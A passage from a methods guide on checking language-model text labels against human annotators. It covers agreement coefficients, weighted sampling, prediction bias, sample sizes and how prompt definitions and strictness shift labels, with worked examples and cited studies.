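| Human majority with VADER (Cohen's kappa) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Human majority with TextBlob (Cohen's kappa) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

People agreed more on average when they had two categories instead of three, but not every pair did. In the three-way task, kappa for pairs of people ranged from 0.20 to 0.58. When the question was only whether a tweet was negative, one pair had a kappa of 0.80 and another had 0.03. The exact figures may not hold for other texts, because there were only 100 tweets, all collected with a search for one area of a South African township.

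Twitter-roBERTa-base agreed with individual raters better than they agreed with one another, with an average kappa of 0.53 against an average of 0.38 between two people. The gap in the table is much larger, 0.73 against 0.39, because the 0.73 compares the tool with the majority, in which individual quirks partly cancel out, while the 0.39 compares individuals with one another.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) makes such comparisons fair in two ways. It compares the model with each person and each person with the others, as in the last calculation. It also holds out one person and scores that person against the pooled label of the rest, in the same way as the model. On a benchmark of summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo scored significantly below the held-out person on every criterion. *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations* (2017) had earlier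 found the opposite. A random crowd worker matched the average of nine others on 76.1% of tweets, while the paper's own model, far smaller than today's language models, reached 82.4%.

### Random or enriched samples

A random sample represents the whole collection but may contain few positive texts. If 6% of posts are hateful, a random sample of 400 will include about 24 hateful posts, too few for a precise estimate of recall. An enriched sample contains extra texts that are likely to be positive, often because a model or a keyword search has flagged them. Enrichment gives more positive texts for the same money but distorts the scores unless the researcher corrects for the uneven sampling.

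Suppose a model flags 500 of 10,000 posts as hateful. The researcher draws 200 flagged and 200 unflagged posts at random, and human labellers find 160 hateful posts in the first group and 4 in the second. The model flagged 160 of the 164 hateful posts in the sample, a recall of 0.98. But each flagged post in the sample represents 2.5 posts in the collection, and each unflagged one represents 47.5. Weighting the counts this way gives about 400 flagged and 190 unflagged hateful posts in the collection, so recall is only 0.68.

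*Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria* (2026) used this kind of weighting for a sample of 400 messages drawn from 26 groups. The weighting hardly changed the accuracy, which was about 0.86 with or without it. Weighting only works if every text had some chance of selection. If researchers label only posts that contain a slur, they cannot use weights to estimate how much hate speech without slurs the model missed.

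### A pilot and independent work

A pilot is a small trial in which people label a few texts and report where the instructions are unclear. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political bias in models, three raters first labelled the same 12 texts, which the researchers used only to settle the instructions. The raters then worked separately, without knowing which model had produced each text. Pilot texts should stay out of the final comparison because the researcher has already adjusted the instructions to fit them.

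Labellers should also work without seeing the model's answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that letting a model label first and having people correct it makes the labels a less reliable test of the model. Their 410 crowd workers made more than 7,000 annotations of excerpts from recorded community conversations. In the main experiment, workers applied 20 labels to 200 excerpts about health and Covid vaccination in New York, with five workers per excerpt. A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen, and another group saw a list from Llama 3.1.

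Without suggestions, a majority of workers chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. With suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the presentation. Schroeder and colleagues then scored each model against the majority labels, using the average weighted F1 across the 20 categories:

| Model | Workers saw no suggestions | Workers saw that model's suggestions as a list |
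|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were the same in both columns, and only the human labels differed. This difference could also alter a study's findings. When workers labelled without help, they marked 4 excerpts as mentioning basing vaccine decisions on data. When workers saw GPT-4's list, they marked 19, which changed this motive from a rare one to one of the more common ones.

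Some of the increase may be a real improvement, because a worker choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one that a suggestion would bring to mind. The experiment had no expert labels to check this against. Either way, the assisted labels can't serve as an independent test of the model that suggested them. They also exaggerate agreement among people, since everyone saw the same suggestions. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without help and on 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

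Workers who saw suggestions felt that they understood the task better, but they took 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 in the control group. Part of the extra time went on a question about the suggestions. Experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers, but the study did not test this. It is safer to collect the test labels first, without assistance, and use model suggestions only on other texts.

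### The same task for people and model

Human labellers should receive the same instructions as the model. If people get a page of examples and the model gets one sentence, the researcher cannot tell whether a disagreement comes from the model or from the missing examples. Wang and colleagues gave workers and models identical definitions, but the labelling site could not display emojis, so only the models saw them. Fewer than 10% of posts contained emojis, but an emoji can be the only sign that a post is satire.

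The human labellers and the model must also have the same permitted answers. If people can choose "cannot determine" but the model must answer yes or no, the model will seem to make errors on texts that people could decline to judge. Both must be given the same context, because a labeller who can see the post a comment replies to may recognise sarcasm that isn't clear from the comment alone.

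## Measuring agreement and the direction of error

Raw agreement is the share of texts to which two labellers give the same label. Raw agreement between a model and the reference labels is the same as accuracy. It is hard to compare across tasks because labellers who ignored the texts would still agree some of the time, and how often they would agree depends on the number of categories. Two people who pick labels at random match on half of the texts with two categories and on a third with three.

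Researchers therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

coefficient = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. The common coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate Aₑ.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers who labelled the same texts. It calculates the agreement expected by chance, Aₑ, from how often each labeller used each category. If p₁ₖ and p₂ₖ are the shares of texts that the first and second labeller put in category k, then Aₑ = Σₖ p₁ₖp₂ₖ.

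Fleiss' kappa is for several labellers, with the same number of labels on every text. Observed agreement on text i is the share of pairs of labellers who agree,

Pᵢ = Σₖ nᵢₖ(nᵢₖ − 1) / (m(m − 1)),

where m is the number of labellers and nᵢₖ the number who chose category k. If three people split two to one, one pair in three agrees, so Pᵢ = 1/3. Aₒ is the average of Pᵢ over all texts. Chance agreement is Σₖ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of all labels, from everyone together, that fall in category k.

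Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead: α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, observed over expected disagreement. It suits projects in which some people skipped some texts, and it can treat a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller disagreement. For two labellers and a yes/no label, it reduces to

α = 1 − (n − 1)d / (n₀n₁),

where d is the number of texts on which they differ, n the total number of labels (twice the number of texts), and n₀ and n₁ the numbers of "no" and "yes" labels.

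*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen label ten items. Meg says "yes" to two and Owen to four. They agree on six items, but both say "yes" to only one.

| Measure | Agreement expected by chance | Value | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | not considered | 0.60 | Beside any of the others |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56 | 0.09 | Two labellers, same texts |
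| Fleiss' kappa | 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 | 0.05 | Several labellers, equal number of labels per text |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.56, after a correction for the small sample | 0.10 | Any number of labellers, missing labels, ordered scales |

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) shows that alpha pools everyone's labels, as Fleiss' kappa does, and that these two measures converge as the number of texts grows. Cohen's kappa remains slightly different whenever the two labellers use the categories at different rates, so *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) is not quite right to describe alpha for two labellers as equivalent to Cohen's kappa.

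### Rare categories

Suppose two people agree on 90 of 100 comments, and each of them marks the same number as hateful. Their kappa depends heavily on what that number is:

| Comments each person marks hateful | Chance agreement | Kappa | Comments both mark hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 45 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0 |

Statisticians call a low kappa at high raw agreement the "kappa paradox". In this example, though, the low values are appropriate, because the two people who each marked five comments as hateful did not agree on any of them. Their 90% agreement comes entirely from comments that neither marked.

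A more serious problem is that kappa becomes unstable. Suppose two people each mark four of 100 comments and have two in common. Raw agreement is 0.96 and kappa is 0.48. If one of them changes a single label so that they have three in common, raw agreement rises to 0.97 and kappa to 0.65. Nakamura and colleagues met this problem in four of their 14 political science tasks, where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. In each, their three coders agreed on more than 85% of texts, but alpha was below 0.45.

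If one labeller never uses the rare category, observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance, and kappa is exactly zero however often the two labellers agree. This happened in some of the checks in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harm from AI. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 on one rating scale, although 78.6% of the scores matched exactly and the rest differed by one point.

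Some statisticians prefer coefficients that react less to rare categories. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared several and recommended Bangdiwala's B-statistic, with Gwet's AC1 also fairly stable. But for the two people who each labelled five comments hateful and agreed on none of them, AC1 is 0.89 and B is 0.90. These coefficients stay high because they give most weight to the common category, which is a defect when the rare category is the one of interest. It is safer to report raw agreement together with kappa or alpha and agreement on the positive class. Positive agreement, which usually has the same formula as F1, is zero in this case.

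### Two prompts with nearly the same score

Suppose people mark 100 of 1,000 comments as hateful. With a broad prompt, a model marks 160 comments, 80 of them correctly. With a strict prompt, it marks 60, of which 50 are correct.

| | Broad prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 50 |
| False positives | 80 | 10 |
| False negatives | 20 | 50 |
| True negatives | 820 | 890 |
| Accuracy | 900/1,000 = 0.90 | 940/1,000 = 0.94 |
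| Precision | 80/160 = 0.50 | 50/60 = 0.83 |
| Recall | 80/100 = 0.80 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| F1 | 160/260 = 0.62 | 100/160 = 0.63 |
| Chance agreement | 0.16 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.772 | 0.06 × 0.10 + 0.94 × 0.90 = 0.852 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.90 − 0.772)/0.228 = 0.56 | (0.94 − 0.852)/0.148 = 0.59 |
| Prediction bias | 16% − 10% = +6 points | 6% − 10% = −4 points |

The choice of prompt matters a great deal in practice, but a researcher who reported only F1 and kappa would miss this, because both scores are almost the same for the two prompts. A moderator using the broad prompt would remove 80 comments that people consider acceptable, while one using the strict prompt would leave up half of the hateful ones. A study of how common hate speech is would report 16% with the broad prompt and 6% with the strict one, when people found 10%.

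Prediction bias, the last row of the table, shows the difference. It is the share of texts the model labels positive minus the base rate, which works out as

prediction bias = (FP − FN) / all texts.

A positive value means over-labelling and a negative value means under-labelling. Casanova and colleagues use this measure for language models. According to Shankar and Bangdiwala, Byrt and colleagues had already proposed the same quantity in 1993 as a "bias index" to accompany kappa when comparing two observers.

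Agreement measures cannot replace the prediction bias, because they treat the two labellers alike. If the model and the people exchanged labels, every false positive would become a false negative and vice versa, but accuracy, F1, kappa and alpha would stay the same. Precision and recall would swap values, and the prediction bias would change sign, from +6 to −6 points for the broad prompt. Kappa can even rise slightly when errors become one-sided. With 80 shared positives, 820 shared negatives and 100 errors, kappa is 0.558 if the errors are split evenly between false positives and false negatives, and 0.567 if they are all false positives.

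Casanova and colleagues gave models definitions borrowed from other datasets and, in real data, found two that produced similar accuracy but opposite biases. A narrow definition of hate speech gave an average accuracy of 82.6% and a prediction bias of −7.2 points, while a broader definition of offensive language gave 81.9% and +5.1 points.

Labels can have zero bias and still be poor. A model with 50 false positives and 50 false negatives in the same 1,000 comments would have no bias, but its F1 would be 0.50. Half of the comments it marked would be marked wrongly, even though the total would be right. Some researchers instead report the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which is 4 to 1 for the broad prompt and 1 to 5 for the strict one. The ratio shows the direction of the error but not its size, since 4 errors against 1 gives the same ratio as 80 against 20. The bias in points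 also measures how far off an estimated share is, which is the starting point for correcting it.

### Human agreement as the yardstick

A kappa of 0.56 between a model and human labellers may be poor or excellent, depending on the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, repeats a common convention that values above 0.6 are acceptable and those above 0.8 are strong. These thresholds don't account for how difficult the texts are or how rare the category is. Agreement between people who labelled the same texts under the same instructions is a benchmark that accounts for both factors, provided the researcher measures it with the same coefficient used for the model.

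In the seven tasks where Nakamura and colleagues' coders agreed best, average alpha between people was 0.61, and 12 of the 13 models reached between 0.47 and 0.64 with the same people. In the other seven tasks, alpha between people was only 0.28, so the 0.29 to 0.44 that the same 12 models reached does not by itself show that they failed. A poor codebook can cause such low figures. When the researchers clarified the rules for one task, agreement between people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to the new level.

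A model can also match human agreement more easily when that agreement is low. The three coders in that study had no training or pilot round and did not discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. Their alpha was −0.02 on the task of judging whether a text used emotive rhetoric. Matching people at that level is no evidence that a model labels well. High agreement does not prove that the labels are right either, because two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong, as Artstein and Poesio point out.

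When the reference is a majority vote, a model can agree with it more often than two people agree with each other, so human agreement is not a ceiling on the model's score, though it is sometimes called one. If three people and a model each label 20% of texts wrongly, independently of one another, two of the people agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of texts. The majority vote of the three is right on 89.6%, so the model agrees with it on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 74%. This is six points higher than the agreement between two people, although the model is only as accurate as each person.

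Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, found this pattern with a human expert. Crowd workers had labelled German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.47. The expert relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' labels, and had a kappa of 0.73 with their majority vote. The vote accounts for part of that gap, but the expert's average kappa with individual workers was still 0.65. A careful labeller can agree with careless labellers more than they agree with one another, so agreement among human labellers is not a strict upper limit on how well another labeller can agree with them, even without a majority vote.

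The previous section's comparison with a held-out person removes the advantage that a majority vote gives the model. The alternative annotator test turns this comparison into a formal rule for deciding when a model can replace human labellers.

### Scoring against the spread of human labels

When a researcher keeps the spread of human answers instead of a majority label, the simplest score for a model's answer is the share of people who chose the same label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses this measure. If three of five people call a comment hateful, the answer "hateful" scores 0.6 and "not hateful" scores 0.4. A perfect score is therefore impossible when people disagree. If the most popular label gets 80% of the votes on average, a model that gives one label per text cannot average more than 0.8.

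A model can also produce a spread of its own. The researcher can read off the probabilities it assigns to the permitted labels, run the prompt several times with some randomness, or count the votes of several models. Two measures are common for comparing this spread, q, with the human one, p. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

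JSD = ½ Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σₖ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ).

Both run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Here are the values for a comment that 60% of people call hateful:

| Model's probability of "hateful" | TV | JSD | Model minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (a single label) | 0.40 | 0.24 | +40 points |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.09 | +30 points |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
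| 30% | 0.30 | 0.07 | −30 points |

Neither distance shows the direction of error, so the signed difference should accompany them. Averaged over all texts, this difference is the prediction bias, calculated from shares of votes instead of yes/no labels. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) calculates it for each emotion to find which emotions models over-predict.

*Beyond Hard Labels* found that probabilities were closer to the human votes than single labels were in all six combinations of dataset and model it tested. The remaining distance may still be large, so it should also be compared with the distance between human labellers. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) measured this by repeatedly splitting its human labellers into two groups and comparing them. With the more detailed set of labels, the average divergence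 was 0.35 between the two groups, 0.39 between people and a set of models combined, and 0.69 between people and randomised labels.

The votes of several models are a poor guide to how divided people are. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine models with 100 human labels per item on whether one sentence follows from another. The average total variation distance between the models' votes and the human labels was 0.19 on the third of items where people agreed most and 0.35 on the third where they agreed least. The models tended to choose the same answer even when people were split.

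A few votes give only a rough estimate of how people are divided, as the earlier example of five labellers showed. Hakimi and colleagues therefore estimated a probability for each comment from its votes. The simplest method used a flat prior, so that v positive votes out of m give (v + 1)/(m + 2), and three out of three becomes 0.80. A second method gave more weight to labellers who seemed more reliable. Neither method changed which sources of training labels did best, so the study's main result did not depend on using the majority vote.

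### How many texts a reliable estimate needs

Recall is calculated only from the texts that people marked positive, which in the example above are 100 of the 1,000 they labelled. The standard error of a recall r based on n positives is √(r(1 − r)/n). For the broad prompt this is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, and the 95% interval is about 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.04, or 0.72 to 0.88. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, is 0.71 to 0.87. For the strict prompt, both methods give 0.40 to 0.60.

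To get a margin of ±w, a researcher needs about 1.96² × r(1 − r)/w² positive texts. For an expected recall of 0.80:

| Margin | Positive texts needed | Random texts to label, base rate 10% | Random texts to label, base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 62 | 620 | 1,240 |
| ±0.05 | 246 | 2,460 | 4,920 |
| ±0.03 | 683 | 6,830 | 13,660 |

Enriching the sample with texts that the model flagged does not always make the estimate of recall more precise. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, the estimate of 0.68 depended on four hateful posts among 200 that the model had not flagged. The 95% interval for the share of unflagged posts that are hateful runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. Across all 9,500 unflagged posts, that puts recall between about 0.46 and 0.84. Labelling more unflagged posts would narrow this range much faster than labelling more flagged ones.

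Prediction bias is easier to estimate because every text contributes to it. Its standard error is √(FP + FN − (FP − FN)²/N)/N, where N is the number of texts. With 1,000 comments, the 95% interval is +4.1 to +7.9 points for the broad prompt and −5.5 to −2.5 for the strict one, so the direction of error is clear for both. The kappas have margins of roughly ±0.08 and ±0.10, much larger than the 0.03 difference between them. With only 100 comments and the same error rates, the interval for the broad prompt would run from −0.1 to +12.1 points, and the researcher could not rule out zero bias.

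## How a broader or stricter prompt shifts the labels

When a model labels too many texts positive, the natural response is to make the prompt stricter. A researcher can narrow the definition, require explicit evidence in the text, or tell the model to answer "no" in doubtful cases. Suppose a prompt defines hate speech as language that insults or demeans a person or group, and contains no other rules. This is how a labeller that followed every instruction perfectly would treat three invented comments after each change:

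| Comment | Starting prompt | Only attacks on a protected characteristic count | The comment must name its target | Doubtful cases get "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harbour Party voters are vermin." | Hateful | Not hateful | Hateful | Hateful |
| "They should all go back where they came from." | Hateful | Hateful | Not hateful | Hateful |
| "You know what those people are like." | Unclear | Unclear | Not hateful | Not hateful |

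The second comment fails the evidence rule because it names nobody, but it is not a doubtful case, since most readers would take it as an attack on immigrants. Each of the three changes removes different comments.

Real models are less predictable than this ideal labeller. In experiments, a narrower definition fairly consistently reduces the number of positive labels. There is less evidence about the other two changes, and general requests for caution or leniency have sometimes had no effect or the opposite effect.

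### Borrowing another dataset's definition

Casanova and colleagues tested how including a definition written for a different dataset in the prompt affects a model's labels. They used nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several Llama and Mistral models, and drew 1,000 texts from each of five datasets. Two contain tweets, and the others contain game chat, comments on Fox News stories and forum comments. The models labelled the texts with no definition, with the dataset's own definition and with borrowed ones. Five of the six borrowed definitions came from the test datasets, and the sixth came from CONDA, another collection of game chat. The models also rated their confidence in each label from 0 to 100.

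| Definition in the prompt | What counts | Accuracy (%) | Labels changed (%) | Bias (points) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own | Varies | 82.0 | 11.3 | "ref" | 88.1 |
| Fox News hate speech | Threatening or demeaning someone over their identity | 82.6 | 17.5 | −7.2 | 90.6 |
| Twitter hate speech | Hatred or insults aimed at a group over attributes such as race; other insults excluded | 78.5 | 23.1 | −12.1 | 88.1 |
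| GameTox toxicity | Hate, threats, extremism, insults, or anything that spoils the game | 79.6 | 15.4 | +0.5 | 86.5 |
| OLID offensive language | Insults, threats and profanity | 81.9 | 10.9 | +5.1 | 89.1 |
| Jigsaw toxicity | Rude or disrespectful comments likely to drive someone away | 81.1 | 9.2 | +8.8 | 85.0 |
| CONDA toxicity | Open or implied toxicity in game chat, including sarcasm | 76.4 | 13.3 | +13.1 | 88.5 |

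"Labels changed" is the share of labels that differ from those the model gave without a definition. The two narrow definitions, which require an attack on someone's identity, lowered the share of positive labels, and the two broadest raised it.

The paper leaves some doubt about what its bias figures are measured against. Its methods section defines prediction bias against the base rate, but its results table has "ref" in the row for the datasets' own definitions, which suggests that those results are the zero point. The published accuracies fit the base-rate reading poorly. With the Fox News definition, six of the models labelled 75.5% of the Jigsaw comments correctly. If 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in the full dataset, the models must have wrongly flagged at least 14.9% of all the comments. An average bias of −7.2 points against the base rate would then require the models to miss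 most of the toxic Jigsaw comments while flagging that many harmless ones, which is unlikely. Either the samples contained more toxic texts than the full datasets, or the figures show differences from the results with the datasets' own definitions. Both readings put the definitions in the same order, with about 25 points between the lowest figure and the highest.

Average confidence hardly changed, from 87.0 without a definition to between 85.0 and 90.6 with the borrowed ones. Casanova and colleagues call this a calibration failure, but they acknowledge that the scores may only reflect certainty about the label given the instructions. A person told to apply a narrow rule could be just as sure. Either way, high confidence does not show that the prompt contains the right definition.

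### Why a "wrong" definition can score better

Average accuracy was higher with the definition borrowed from the Fox News dataset (82.6%) than with the datasets' own definitions (82.0%). But the first average excludes the Fox News comments, which are among the hardest to label, because a definition counts as borrowed only on other datasets. When six of the models were given no definition, excluding those comments raised their average accuracy from 79.6% across all five datasets to 81.5%. That increase is larger than the 0.6-point lead, so the lead is weak evidence that the borrowed definition was better.

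Comparisons within one dataset avoid this problem. On the Fox News comments, the same six models averaged 72.3% without a definition, 61.6% with CONDA's broad definition and 78.4% with the narrow definition from the Twitter dataset. A definition borrowed from another dataset can therefore work clearly better than no definition.

A stricter prompt raises accuracy when more than half of the positive labels it removes are false positives. This is why the strict prompt in the earlier example was more accurate than the broad one, even though it missed more hateful comments. If a model tends to apply the positive label too often, a definition that is too narrow for the dataset can offset this and raise accuracy.

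Casanova and colleagues suggest two other explanations. A dataset's annotators may have applied a standard closer to the borrowed definition than to their own published one, as the annotators with unwritten conventions did in other datasets. A borrowed definition may also be clearer, or closer to the concept the model learned in training. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

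The paper concludes that the choice of definition matters more than the choice of model, because accuracy on the Fox News comments varied by 17 points between definitions and by only about 5 points on average between models. This compares the most extreme dataset with an average. Across all five datasets, the gap between the best and worst borrowed definition averaged 8.7 points, which still supports the conclusion, but by a smaller margin.

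### Setting strictness by severity

A definition can also become narrower by requiring more serious harm. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this for chatbot moderation. Annotators sorted 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 chatbot responses into five levels of severity, from benign to extreme. A "strict" platform treats everything above benign as unsafe, a "moderate" one also allows low severity, and a "loose" one treats only the top two levels as unsafe. "Strict" here means that the platform removes more, whereas a strict prompt, as described so far, gives fewer positive labels.

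GPT-5 received the rules for each platform in its prompt. On the user prompts, its F1 was 71.0 under the strict rules, 77.6 under the moderate ones and 71.3 under the loose ones. Ding and colleagues treat such swings as a sign that models adapt poorly to changing rules. But F1 depends on the share of prompts that count as unsafe, which falls from 50% under the strict rules to 37.5% under the moderate ones and 25% under the loose ones. A moderator that flagged everything would score 66.7, 54.5 and 40.0. GPT-5 beat that by only about 4 points under the strict rules, but by 31 under the loose ones. It seems to have had most trouble when it had to count mild cases as unsafe, which the raw F1 scores don't show.

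An operator can also keep the same prompt and adjust strictness afterwards. Ding and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score each text's risk from 0 to 100, so the operator only has to move the cutoff. With cutoffs chosen on labelled examples, the model's F1 on user prompts averaged 81.8 across the three sets of rules, compared with 73.3 for GPT-5. Some of that advantage probably comes from training on a similar scoring scheme, and a researcher using zero-shot prompts would not have the benefit of that training.

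### Asking for caution, leniency or evidence

Changing the definition requires a decision about what belongs in the category. It is much easier to add a sentence asking the model to be careful, but the results are erratic. Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, added a warning that wrongly choosing the positive label was worse than wrongly choosing the negative one, or the reverse. This is close to a rule for doubtful cases, although it describes the cost of an error and leaves the model to work out what to do. In one task the models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and in the other whether an abstract supported a claim from a clinical trial. The table shows how the number of positive labels changed, calculated from the published precision and recall:

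| Task | Model | A wrong "yes" is worse | A wrong "no" is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical sentences | Llama-3.2-3B | −4% | +39% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | +2% | +11% |
| Supported claims | Llama-3.2-3B | +3% | +4% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | −3% | 0% |

The first warning should have reduced the number of positive labels in all four cases, but did so in only two, and by very little. It also lowered Llama's precision on the grammar task from 0.87 to 0.76, although it was meant to raise precision. The second warning worked on the grammar task but had almost no effect on the medical one. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so newer models may respond better.

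A model asked to be more lenient can mark more errors instead of fewer. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked models to mark errors in short summaries of hotel descriptions. GPT-4o marked 556 errors, while two sets of crowd workers marked 320 and 315. When the researchers asked the models to be more lenient and showed them an example of a correct summary, the models marked more errors than before. The paper gives no figures for the increase, and because both changes were made together, it isn't clear which one caused it. Still, the result is a good reason to recount the positive labels after every prompt change, even one whose effect seems obvious.

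An explicit rule for doubtful cases is more precise than a general request for caution. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots and human annotators the same instructions for labelling Bengali social media comments, including a rule to answer "No" if it was unclear whether a comment was hateful. Of 500 comments, the human annotators marked 46 as hateful, Claude 26, Gemini 11, Grok 10 and ChatGPT 9. The chatbots' prediction bias therefore ranged from −4.0 to −7.4 percentage points.

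Pramanik and colleagues blame the rule for this under-labelling, but the models and people they compared all had the rule, so the comparison can't establish the cause. The chatbots may instead have missed hostility expressed in informal Bengali. The study's sentiment results also suggest that such rules don't affect every model in the same way. A similar rule told both models and people to choose "Neutral" when the sentiment was unclear. Three chatbots chose it for 446 to 470 comments and Claude for 173, compared with 316 for the people.

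An evidence rule aims to stop a model from reading too much into a text. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) gives examples of that error. Models checked British police logs for evidence that a person was homeless, mentally ill, or misusing alcohol or drugs, and graded the evidence as absent, uncertain or strong. People who reviewed the labels agreed with more than 96% of the "no evidence" labels for each vulnerability. Typical errors among the positive labels were treating a hotel stay as a sign of homelessness, a hospital visit as a sign of mental illness, and a single instance of drug use as long-term abuse.

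*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) describes a related error. A model instructed to find passages that used a criterion to justify a judgement also marked passages that only discussed whether the criterion was relevant. For cases like these, an evidence rule has to specify the missing evidence, for example "the log must state that the person has nowhere to live". "Be strict about evidence" does not specify what counts as evidence. These examples show which errors such a rule should target, but not how many it would prevent.

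### Separating a change of rule from a change of wording

When a researcher replaces one definition with another, both the rule and the wording change. New wording might change some labels even if the rule stayed the same. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. For six concepts, they took competing definitions from published codebooks and studies, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They also paraphrased some definitions without changing their rules.

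For two versions of a definition, d and d′, the disagreement rate is the share of texts that receive different labels:

δ(d, d′) = (1/n) Σᵤ 1[y(u, d) ≠ y(u, d′)].

Here n is the number of texts, y(u, d) is the label of text u under definition d, and the expression 1[…] equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. Two averages follow:

- **Definition sensitivity** is the average δ over all pairs of competing definitions of a concept.
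- **The paraphrase floor** is the average δ over all pairs of wordings of the same definition.

There were five definitions of protest, which form 10 pairs, and four definitions of each other concept, which form 6. Seven of the 25 definitions had two paraphrases each, which brought the total to 39 prompts. Three recent models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5, labelled every text as INCLUDE, EXCLUDE or INDETERMINATE. The last label was for texts that lacked a fact the definition required. Each cell below gives definition sensitivity first and the paraphrase floor second, in percent:

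| Concept | Gemma | Qwen | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |

Definition sensitivity was higher than the paraphrase floor in all 18 cases, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.0, so the labels depended on the rule as well as on its wording. The floors were still substantial. A researcher who only reworded an assassination definition could expect more than one label in ten to change.

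For Sonnet, some of the floor is random variation, since the researchers ran it through a tool that offered no control over randomness. When they repeated the same prompts on a small sample of texts, 12.2% of the assassination labels changed, about as many as after a paraphrase. Only 5.0% of the protest labels changed, well below the floor of 12.0%. Repeating an identical prompt is an easy way to tell how much of a paraphrase floor comes from wording.

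These figures measure only how much the labels changed. A model could change many labels in response to a new definition and still misapply it. Mamaev and colleagues had no reference labels and state that they cannot vouch for the accuracy of the models' labels. Two of the assassination definitions allow a limited check. They differ only in that the stricter one requires the victim to die, so every text that meets it must also meet the looser one. Of the texts that a model labelled INCLUDE under the stricter definition, only 90.4% to 95.5% received the same label under the looser one. For each of the remaining texts, at least one of the two labels must be wrong.

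These figures also depend on the choice of texts. The protest and assassination collections deliberately include borderline cases, and the terrorism definitions were tested on the assassination texts. For all three concepts, labels would probably be less sensitive to the prompt on ordinary news.

### One batch, one label

Sonnet's 61.0% for fake news is the highest figure in the table and the least informative. The texts were single-sentence claims, but some definitions require facts about the outlet that published the claim. Within each of five of the six fake-news prompts, Sonnet gave at least 98.8% of the texts the same label. If it labelled almost everything EXCLUDE under one definition and INDETERMINATE under another, the two sets of labels disagreed almost completely, even though Sonnet had hardly distinguished between the texts.

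Sonnet received the texts in batches of up to 50 and tended to give every text in a batch the same label. Under the original wording of one definition, it labelled four of the twelve batches INDETERMINATE and the other eight EXCLUDE. Under both paraphrases of that definition, it labelled every text EXCLUDE, so those four batches account for the entire floor of 22.2%. When the researchers reran one of the four batches with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed to EXCLUDE.

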